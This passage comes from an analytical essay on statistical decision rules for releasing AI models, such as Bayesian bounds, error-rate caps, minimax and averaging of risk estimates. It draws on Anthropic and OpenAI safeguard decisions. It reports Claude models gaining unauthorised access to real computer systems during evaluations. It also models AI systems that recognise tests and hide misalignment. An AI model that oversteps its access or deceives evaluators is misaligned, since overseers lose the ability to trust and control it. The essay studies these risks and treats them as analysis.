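The worst prior places the 90% at exactly a hundredth of the human rate and the 10% just above the human rate. A car that was far more dangerous than a human driver would probably have an accident during testing, so the hardest case to rule out is a car that is only slightly too dangerous. If p is the human rate per mile and e is a hundredth of it, the odds that the car is too dangerous after n miles without a death are

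(0.10/0.90) × ((1 − p)/(1 − e))ⁿ

This calculation again multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. For 95% confidence, the odds against safety must fall to 1/19. That takes about 69 million miles for an assessor who began 90% confident, about 144 million for one who began 80% confident, as in the running example, and 476 million for one who began 10% confident. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which uses no prior belief, lies within this range.

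The initial confidence can come partly from a base rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to have no safety faults. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that an AI model responds harmfully to at most 1 prompt in 10,000, and calls the model unsafe if the rate is above 1 in 1,000. If the prompts are independent, the same method requires 901 prompts with no harmful response to release the model at L = 9, and 2,805 at L = 50.

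The method can also give a past record partial weight. Suppose an old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. If she is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because she had a strong belief about the old version's safety, but for the new one she has only a belief about how it compares with the old.

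Safety evidence can lose much of its value when conditions change, even if the system does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this case, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. A developer who cites millions of safe conversations with an earlier model may also need to discount them heavily, since both the model and its users may have changed.

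This caution can require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the method with an ordinary analysis that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start. For one set of reliability targets, the ordinary analysis requires 4,602 tests without a failure, and the conservative one requires roughly 39,000 to 52,000. If assessors assert too little, a single failure can also make the worst-case chance of future success zero, no matter how many successes come before or after it.

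"Conservative" also has no fixed meaning, because the worst prior depends on the question. A model that is only just unsafe is the hardest to rule out, but a much more harmful one may add more to the expected damage, even though it is less likely to pass the tests. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that conclusions can also be dangerously optimistic when a log records that a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

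### When more clean tests make things worse

Conservative Bayesian inference can also allow for doubt about whether tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who begins 75% confident that a piece of software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Tests without a failure increase her confidence at first. But if she gives any weight to the possibility that successes tend to cluster, further successes eventually reduce her confidence, because the tests may have been too easy or the testers may have overlooked failures.

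A version of the running example shows how this happens. Suppose 80% of models are safe and respond harmfully to 1 prompt in 10,000, while 20% are unsafe and respond harmfully to 1 in 1,000. One in ten of the unsafe models recognises tests and never responds harmfully in them, while safe models behave the same in tests as in use. After about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 20% to about 4%. After 30,000, it rises to 33%, because we would expect about three harmful responses from a safe model by then, so seeing none is evidence that the model recognises the tests.

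Salako and Zhao find that a few failures among many successes can eventually justify more confidence in a system than a perfect record, because they make it less likely that the tests are incapable of revealing failures. A developer whose model has passed tens of thousands of tests without one harmful response should therefore check that the tests can detect harm before she runs any more. The finding doesn't apply to software that might have no faults at all, because faultless software would pass every test even if the tests could reveal failures.

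## Decision rules that need no agreed probability

Updating a base rate works only if everyone involved accepts the same base rate. A developer may argue that older models are a poor reference class for hers, and a regulator may refuse to start from any figure the developer prefers. Statisticians and economists have developed rules for choosing between actions in this situation, but each rule reintroduces disputed judgements in its own way.

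### Capping the false-release rate

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed choosing a test by its two error rates alone. For a release decision, this means capping the false-release rate and choosing the rule with the lowest false-hold rate among those within the cap. They proved that the best rule is to release a model when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is below a cutoff, set as high as the cap allows.

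Suppose an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 100 and a safe one to 1 in 1,000, and testers use 520 independent prompts. Fewer harmful responses always mean a lower likelihood ratio, so the testers only have to decide how many to allow:

| Harmful responses allowed | False-release rate | False-hold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 1.6% |

With a cap of 5%, the best rule is to allow one harmful response. Allowing none would also meet the cap, but it would hold back four times as many safe models. Choosing this rule doesn't require an estimate of how common unsafe models are. The testers have to fix the number of prompts in advance, because a developer who can keep testing until her model passes will release more unsafe models than the table shows.

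OpenAI made a similar choice for one of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent, a system released in July 2025 that browses the web and runs code. A fast filter picks out conversations about biology so that a slower monitor can check them for dangerous content. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI set the filter's cutoff to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing the filter caught 96%, and about 26% of what it flagged had nothing to do with biology. That seems a sensible trade, since a false alarm leads only to a second check.

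### The burden of proof

In Neyman and Pearson's method, the null hypothesis is the one that stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. In the table above, the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, so the developer has to prove safety. If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, the 5% cap applies to false holds, and the best rule allows two harmful responses. A regulator would then release a model with exactly two harmful responses, which she would have held under the first null hypothesis.

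The burden of proof matters most when the test is weak. With only 50 prompts, about 61% of unsafe models would get a clean result. If the developer has to prove safety, even a clean result is not enough to justify release. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer can release any model with a clean result and has little incentive to run a longer test.

In one study from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, the burden of proof was on showing danger. People without a background in the field took quizzes about making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, with and without the agent. On abrin, they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. The null hypothesis was that the agent did not have a large effect, defined as more than 0.6 standard deviations. OpenAI found no significant evidence against this (p = 0.95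 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax).

A small study may miss a real effect, but these p-values are so high that we can reverse the burden of proof and ask OpenAI to show that there was no large effect. If the agent's true effect had been exactly 0.6 standard deviations, the chance of results this low would have been about 5% for abrin and 1% for anthrax. The anthrax result would therefore pass a 5% test, and the abrin result would be borderline. Neither result rules out a moderate effect.

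### What a 5% cap leaves open

A false-release rate is the share of unsafe models that a rule releases, so the share of released models that are unsafe also depends on the base rate. Suppose a rule releases 5% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If 20% of 1,000 models are unsafe, it releases 10 of the 200 unsafe models and 720 of the 800 safe ones, so 1.4% of released models (10/730) are unsafe. If only 2% are unsafe, it releases 1 unsafe model and 882 safe ones, and the share falls to 0.11%, about one-twelfth as high.

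The share also depends on how many safe models the rule releases:

| Safe models released | Unsafe share of released models at a 2% base rate | Unsafe share at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 2% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the developer could be ignoring the evidence and releasing 1 model in 20 at random. She would stay within the cap, but the models she released would be as likely to be unsafe as the ones she held. A regulator who sets a cap should therefore ask for the false-hold rate as well.

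Anyone who chooses a cap also takes a position on the base rate and the costs, usually without saying so. With a known base rate, a decision-maker should release a model when the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × prior odds). In the 520-prompt test, the ratio is about 0.09 for one harmful response and 0.92 for two. Allowing one but not two is therefore the best rule only if L × prior odds is between about 1.1 and 11:

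- at a base rate of 20%, L must be between about 4 and 44;
- at a base rate of 2%, L must be between about 53 and 537.

The 5% cap suits someone with L = 9 if the base rate is 20%, but it is slightly too lax for someone with L = 50. If the base rate is 2%, it is too strict for both. A developer and a regulator could agree on 5% while disagreeing about every assumption that would justify it.

A cap still has the practical advantage that testers can check a false-release rate on models known to be unsafe. Nobody can check the base rate for a new kind of model until its failures appear.

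### Planning for the worst outcome

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the minimax rule, which picks the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. The worst loss from holding is 1 unit, which occurs when the hold is false, and the worst loss from releasing is L. The rule is therefore to hold whenever L is above 1.

The evidence makes no difference to the minimax decision. Suppose L is 2 and everyone agrees that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe. The expected loss is 0.000002 from releasing and almost 1 from holding, but minimax still requires holding the model. The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that the rule can imply that no amount of evidence should change what we do.

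Wald's own theory partly avoids this problem because it applies the rule to whole testing procedures, chosen before anyone sees the results. A procedure's expected loss is L times its false-release rate if the model is unsafe, and its false-hold rate if the model is safe. With L = 9, the 520-prompt test gives:

| Procedure | Expected loss if unsafe | Expected loss if safe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
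| Allow no harmful responses | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Allow one | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Allow two | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Never release | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of these procedures, allowing one harmful response has the smallest worst case. With L = 50, allowing none is best. The test results now affect the decision, and choosing a procedure this way doesn't require a base rate.

This works only because the loss table compares each action with the right decision about the same model. Suppose we instead count every hold as zero and the release of a safe model as a gain of 1. The worst case for never releasing is then zero, while any procedure that sometimes releases unsafe models has a negative expected payoff if the model is unsafe. The minimax rule would be never to release, however good the test. Savage preferred to measure losses against the best available decision, an approach now known as minimax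 regret.

### A range from 1% to 20%

People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree that it lies somewhere between the two estimates. They can then evaluate each action at the least favourable probability in the range. For releasing, this is 20%, and for holding it is 1%:

- worst expected loss from releasing: 0.20 × L
- worst expected loss from holding: 0.99 × 1

Releasing has the smaller worst case only if 0.20 × L is less than 0.99, so L must be below 4.95. The decision-makers with L = 9 and L = 50 should both hold the model.

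The limit changes if we count a hold as a payoff of zero. Releasing gains 1 if the model is safe and loses L if it is unsafe, so with a 20% probability that it is unsafe, the expected payoff of releasing is 0.80 − 0.20 × L. Releasing is therefore better than holding only if L is below 4.

With a single probability, the two ways of counting always lead to the same decision, because the difference between releasing and holding is the same in both. With a range of probabilities, they can disagree. The limit of 4.95 comes from judging release as if the probability were 20% and holding as if it were 1%, although the model cannot have both probabilities at once. When a hold always counts as zero, only the probability used for release matters, and the limit is 4, the flip point for a probability of 20%. For someone with a loss ratio between 4 and 4.95, the decision depends on whether she counts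 withholding a safe model as a loss or as a missed gain.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this kind of rule a theoretical basis in 1989. In their theory, a person considers a set of probabilities and ranks each action by its lowest expected utility over that set. They showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she follows this rule. The most distinctive condition is that if she is indifferent between two gambles, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because mixing can protect her against being wrong about the probabilities. The rule applies to payoffs, so if holding has the same payoff whether or not the model is safe, the limit is 4.

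Reassuring evidence has very little effect on a rule of this kind unless it lowers the top of the range, so the most pessimistic person whose estimate counts nearly makes the decision alone. If the safety team reduced its estimate from 1% to zero, the limit of 4.95 would rise only to 5, and the limit of 4 would not change. If a critic persuaded everyone to include 50% in the range, the limit of 4.95 would fall to 1.98.

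The parties can reduce this problem by updating every probability in the range on evidence they all accept. If they agree that the safety tests have a likelihood ratio of 0.316, as in the earlier example, the 20% falls to 7.3% and the 1% to about 0.3%. The limit on L then rises from 4.95 to about 13.6, so someone with L = 9 can release the model. This seems the most defensible form of the rule, since the parties need to agree only on the strength of the evidence and on which starting probabilities are reasonable.

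Precautionary principles in environmental law resemble these rules. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is similar to giving weight to the top of the range, although "cost-effective" means that the cost of the precaution still matters. The stricter Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, which amounts to taking "unsafe" as the null hypothesis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that precautions carry risks of their own, so a strict principle can forbid both acting and not acting. For example, if a model would help cyber defenders more than attackers, either releasing or withholding it could lead to serious attacks.

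### Two decisions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below this threshold.

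Anthropic distinguished tests that could rule a dangerous ability out from harder ones that could confirm it. Some of the results for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it, were:

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning, score relative to people without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 | 1.70 |
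| First virology task | Ruled out below 50%, confirmed above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and the group that also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Everyone's plan contained critical failures. The ratio of the two scores, 2.53, was below Anthropic's own limit of 2.8, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. This was reasonable with such small groups. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on the internet-only group's average, and an average of 22% instead of 25% would have raised the ratio to about 2.9, above the limit.

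Outside biosecurity experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, but said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out the risk.

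Anthropic did not apply this standard consistently. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, so these tests did not rule out the danger for it either. Anthropic noted that the scores were below the level that would confirm the danger, and released Sonnet 4 with the ordinary safeguards. The 1.70 in the planning trial and the experts' reports support treating the two models differently, but on the virology tasks Anthropic in effect required evidence that the model was dangerous instead of evidence that it was safe.

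Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent. Under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but applied the safeguards for High capability anyway. Its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it thought a series of small improvements could push a model over it.

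The agent correctly answered 4 of 10 hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But it did no better than o3 on hard virology questions, and experts thought some of its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) still thought that releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI later gave the same explanation for treating gpt-5-thinking as High capability.

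### What the precautions cost

Neither company withheld its model. For Opus 4, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. It also added classifiers, separate models that check requests and responses and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the classifiers require a moderate amount of extra computing and will block some legitimate requests. Vetted users could get exemptions, and Anthropic could remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

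OpenAI's slower monitor caught 84% of dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples, but about 35% of what it flagged was not in the dangerous categories. The company acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. Testers trying to defeat the safeguards also reported 25 cases where the agent seemed too cautious about harmless biology. OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

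In these decisions, the equivalent of a false hold was adding safeguards that the model did not need. That is a much smaller loss than withholding the model, so the loss ratio L could easily have been in the hundreds. With L above 99, even someone who believed the lower estimate of 1% in the running example would choose the precaution. Minimizing expected loss would therefore probably have led both companies to the same decisions as a worst-case rule, which makes their choices poor evidence that either would follow such a rule if it meant giving up a release.

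### When nothing can be ruled out

By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

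This is close to Savage's objection. If no test can rule out danger for any new model, the company applies the same safeguards to all of them, and the test results stop affecting the decision. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading governments and other developers to take precautions.

The same difficulty arose with the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published the sabotage risk report that METR reviewed rather than rely on those judgements alone.

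Cost was another reason for changing the policy. Anthropic had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at what it called "reasonable costs", but thought it might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models by itself. Failing to meet them would have been very expensive because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed in the original policy to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

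In February 2026, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for biological and chemical weapons. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic does not commit to following all of its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because it argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

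Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes its reasoning on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This comparison is closer to weighing expected losses than to a worst-case rule, and it brings back the problem of how much to deduct for what rivals would do anyway. It also brings back probabilities, though they are expressed in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Readers need to know roughly what numbers these words stand for before they can compare them with a threshold.

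OpenAI continued to act before it was certain. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the level above High. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, and after more tests it concluded in September that Astra did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. By then these precautions were more demanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

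Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The developer would then bear the burden of proof during training, when a false hold idles the training run as well as delaying release.

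## Splitting the difference between the two estimates

People who can't agree on a base rate or on who bears the burden of proof often compromise. A developer who estimates a risk of 1% and a regulator who estimates 20% may both accept a figure in between, since neither then has to concede the argument. But there is more than one way to average 1% and 20%, and the choice can determine whether the developer should release the model.

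### Three middles

The arithmetic mean of 20% and 1% is 10.5%. This is just above the 10% threshold for L = 9, so the decision-maker should hold the model.

Someone who thinks in odds would get a lower figure. The two estimates correspond to odds of 0.25 and about 0.0101. Since evidence multiplies odds, the natural midpoint is their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

√(0.25 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.050, a probability of 4.8%

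These odds are about five times the safety team's odds and one fifth of the base-rate odds. With L = 9, the decision-maker should now release.

A third person might write the estimates as "1 in 5" and "1 in 100" and average the 5 and the 100. That gives 1 in 52.5, or 1.9%, which is just low enough for release even at L = 50.

| What people average | Middle | L = 9 | L = 50 | L at which the decision flips |
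|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 10.5% | Hold | Hold | 8.5 |
| Odds, by geometric mean | 4.8% | Release | Hold | 20 |
| The N in "1 in N" | 1.9% | Release | Release | 51.5 |

The arithmetic mean is the right probability for someone who thinks one of the two estimates is correct and considers each equally likely to be the correct one. Ord and colleagues' formula gives the same result for a decision-maker who is 50% confident in the safety case and otherwise falls back on the base rate.

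Averaging the probabilities also keeps totals consistent. Suppose the 20% consists of 19% for dangerous cyber abilities and 1% for dangerous biological ones, the safety team's 1% consists of 0.1% and 0.9%, and no model is unsafe in both ways. Averaging the probabilities for each danger and adding the results gives 10.5%, the same as averaging the totals. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.51% for cyber and 0.95% for biology, which add up to 2.5%, but applying it to the totals gives 4.8%.

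The geometric mean works better when new evidence arrives. Suppose both sides accept a further test with a likelihood ratio of 0.316. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6% whether they average before or after updating. The arithmetic mean gives 3.6% if they average first and 3.8% if they update first, so they could disagree about the order. Statisticians have proved that, under fairly general conditions, the only rules with both advantages are those that use only one person's estimate.

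A comparable argument for averaging the N in "1 in N" is hard to find, but people who state risks in that form could easily average N without noticing.

### Weighting a record by its length

Actuaries have a more principled way of choosing a point between two figures. An insurer that covers an employer for workplace accidents can look at the employer's own record or at the average for its industry. The record of a firm with ten workers is mostly luck, while the record of a firm with 10,000 says a lot about how safe it is. In 1918 the American actuary Albert Whitney proposed a formula for combining them, now called credibility weighting:

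estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate, where Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of cases in the firm's own record, and k is the number at which that record gets half the weight. Hans Bühlmann showed in 1967 that the estimate's expected squared error is smallest when k equals the variance due to luck in a single case, averaged over the group, divided by the variance of the members' true rates. If the members' true rates hardly differ, k is large and the group average gets most of the weight.

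For AI developers, suppose the true share of unsafe models averages 20% and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between developers is 0.10², or 0.01. A single release with a probability r of being unsafe has a variance of r(1 − r), which averages 0.20 − (0.20² + 0.01) = 0.15 across developers. Therefore k is 0.15/0.01, or 15. For the developer whose 12 earlier models were all safe, the results are:

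| Standard deviation between developers | k | Weight on her own record | Estimate for her next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 | 16% | 16.8% |
| 10 points | 15 | 44% | 11.1% |
| 20 points | 3 | 80% | 4.0% |

With L = 9, she should release only if k is 12 or less. Choosing k means deciding how many extra models the industry's record should count as, but with Bühlmann's formula she could estimate it from several developers' records.

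This is a strong defence of compromising between a developer's record and the industry's. It is harder to apply to a safety case, which has no n. With k = 15, the safety team's 1% would need to count as much as about 17 past models for the weighted average to fall below the threshold for L = 9, and about 282 for L = 50. A regulator could get some idea of whether either weight is plausible by checking how often earlier safety cases with similar estimates turned out to be wrong.

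### Disagreement between peers

In 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga gave a different reason for compromise when he defended the equal weight view. Suppose that before you and another person consider a question, you think that if you disagreed, each of you would be equally likely to be right. On Elga's view, you should still think so once you do disagree. Finding the other person's answer surprising is not by itself a reason to trust your own more.

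David Christensen's example from the same year is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out an equal share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argued that each should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as her own. But if one friend's answer is more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably conclude that her friend made the mistake.

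Equal weight means that each friend should divide their confidence between the two answers, not conclude that the share is $44, which is probably wrong whoever made the mistake. For two estimates of risk, this gives the arithmetic mean, because a person who gives 50% confidence to each of 1% and 20% has an overall probability of 10.5%.

Thomas Kelly objected that the equal weight view ignores the two people's original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, and the regulator has assessed it correctly while the developer has misread it as supporting 1%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 10.5%, as if they had reasoned equally well. Kelly thought that a peer's disagreement is some evidence but that the original evidence still counts, so the regulator should move less than the developer.

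The obvious reply is that the regulator can't tell whether she is the one who reasoned well, since the developer thinks the same about himself. Kelly seems right about what the evidence supports, but his view is hard to use to settle a dispute. The equal weight view is easier to follow, if the parties really are peers.

A developer and a regulator are usually not peers. Elga noted that people who disagree about abortion tend to disagree about many related questions too, so they don't regard each other as equally likely to be right. People who disagree about a model's risk likewise probably disagree about whether older models are comparable and whether the tests were realistic. The safety team has also seen test results that the person relying on a base rate may not have seen, while peers in the philosophers' examples have the same evidence.

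People with different evidence should usually combine it, and the result can lie outside the range of their estimates. A safety team that started from 50% and reached 1% has evidence strong enough to lower a base rate of 20% to 0.25%, as calculated earlier, which is lower than any average of 20% and 1%. Equal weighting is most reasonable when the two sides have shared their evidence and still disagree, and neither has a better record of such judgements.

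### Minimising regret

Minimax regret gives a reason to use the arithmetic mean even if the parties aren't peers. The version discussed earlier compared each action with the right decision about the same model, while another version compares each action with the better action at each probability that someone considers possible.

Suppose the parties agree only that the probability p lies between a and b, and that the release threshold p* is somewhere in this range. If a false hold costs 1 unit, the expected loss from releasing minus the expected loss from holding is

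pL − (1 − p) = (1 + L)p − 1 = (1 + L)(p − p*)

The last step uses p* = 1/(1 + L). If p is above p*, this difference is the regret from releasing, and it is largest at b. If p is below p*, the difference is negative, and its size is the regret from holding, which is largest at a:

- largest regret from releasing: (1 + L)(b − p*)
- largest regret from holding: (1 + L)(p* − a)

Releasing is at least as good by this rule when b − p* ≤ p* − a, which rearranges to

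(a + b)/2 ≤ p*

The rule is to compare the arithmetic mean of the two estimates with the release threshold, p*. In the running example, with L = 9, the largest regret is 10 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 1.0 from releasing and 10 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.9 from holding, so the decision-maker should hold, by a small margin. With L = 50, the largest regrets are 9.2 and 0.49, so the margin is much larger. If p* lies outside the range between the estimates, both estimates lead to the same decision, and so does their mean.

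Using this rule doesn't require believing that the probability is 10.5% or that the two estimates are equally reliable. The rule is also less cautious than rules based only on the worst expected loss. It allows release for loss ratios up to about 8.5, compared with 4.95 or 4 under those rules.

The equivalence with averaging holds only for a choice between two actions. Suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights. If we count holding as zero, releasing the model as an online service gains 1 if it is safe and loses 9 if it is unsafe. Publishing the weights gains 2 if it is safe and loses 50 if it is unsafe. The expected payoffs are:

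| Probability unsafe | Hold | Release as a service | Publish the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.90 | 1.48 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −8.40 |

The largest regret from holding is now 1.48, because publishing the weights would have been the best choice at 1%. The largest regret from releasing the model as a service is still 1.0, so the developer should now release it that way, whereas before she should have held it. Adding the option to publish has changed the decision, even though its own largest regret, 8.4, rules it out. This is a serious weakness when a developer has several ways to release a model, because she could change the answer by adding an option she never intends to choose.

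### Who can move the middle

If both sides expect to split the difference, each has a reason to exaggerate. The higher estimate has more influence on the arithmetic mean. If the regulator's figure is above 20%, no estimate from the developer, even zero, can bring the mean down to the 10% threshold for L = 9. If they use the geometric mean of the odds instead, the lower estimate can be decisive. A safety team that claimed 0.15% instead of 1% would lower the combined estimate enough for release at L = 50, and a claim of zero would always make it zero.

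Wage disputes have the same problem, because unions and employers make extreme offers if they expect an arbitrator to choose something in between. In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball has used for salaries since the 1970s, the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers, so an unreasonable one is likely to lose. A regulator could likewise tell a developer that she will adopt whichever estimate has better support. That would discourage exaggeration, but she might have to choose between two bad estimates.

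The average also depends on how many people's estimates are counted. Suppose three reviewers read the same safety case and each estimates 1%, while a fourth person relies on the base rate of 20%. The arithmetic mean is 5.75%, which is low enough for release at L = 9. But if the three reviewers all relied on the same tests, two of them have added very little evidence, and counting them separately gives those tests three-quarters of the weight.

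Averaging can also hide a judgement about how bad each error would be. A cautious person may prefer the arithmetic mean because it is higher, and someone eager to release may prefer the geometric mean of the odds because it is lower. Anyone who chooses an average for this reason counts their view of the two errors twice, once in the probability and again in L. The parties may also agree on 10.5% without discussing L, and then find that they still disagree about release.

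### Anthropic's ratings

Developers who rate risks in words can settle on a middle value without doing any arithmetic. Anthropic's ratings of the risk that misaligned models will contribute to a catastrophe are a useful example. A misaligned model, roughly speaking, acts on goals or reasoning that its developer would reject. The ratings began with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and Anthropic published three more in 2026:

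| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

In February, Anthropic began its argument about Opus 4.6 with something close to a base rate. Under the heading "Prior expectations", it considered its experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers find it to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models for study. It then turned to the alignment assessment, a set of tests of the model itself, from which it concluded that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.

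These two sources of evidence agreed, so no compromise between them was needed. When sources agree, it can be hard to tell which one the conclusion depends on. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed the April assessment of Mythos Preview and suggested that such assessments were not yet critical, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors". If so, a poor assessment would have mattered little in April, but it would matter much more for a model with a higher prior probability of causing a catastrophe.

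The record behind the prior was also incomplete. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real computer system during a security evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found this only in August, in transcripts that an earlier search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no cases as severe beyond the four it already knew about. One missed incident does not show that the February rating was wrong, but "experience with prior models" is weaker evidence when nobody has searched the transcripts thoroughly.

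By April Anthropic was less comfortable. It reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant risks at that model's level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

### How four doubts became "very unlikely"

The August report had a more detailed argument, with eight main claims. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. "Unknown" means that Anthropic has no particular reason to think it exists, "severe" that it could contribute to one of the routes to catastrophe, and "pervasive" that it would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. Anthropic supports this with four smaller claims:

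- experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely;
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely;
- the processes used to train these particular models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it;
- it is unlikely given the alignment assessment.

The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four claims, so it can't be an average of them. Anthropic in effect treats the claims as separate pieces of evidence that reinforce one another, as in a Bayesian update. For example, if experience with earlier models implied a probability of 10%, and the alignment assessment had a likelihood ratio of 0.2, the combined probability would be about 2%.

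But if models can hide their misalignment, all of these pieces are weaker, because earlier models could have left a clean record and new ones could pass the alignment assessment despite being misaligned. Anthropic's Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to hide misalignment, and the company acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

### Why the rating rose

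Anthropic published the report on 14 August, shortly after several incidents in security evaluations. In three of them, which it disclosed on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration had connected these models to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

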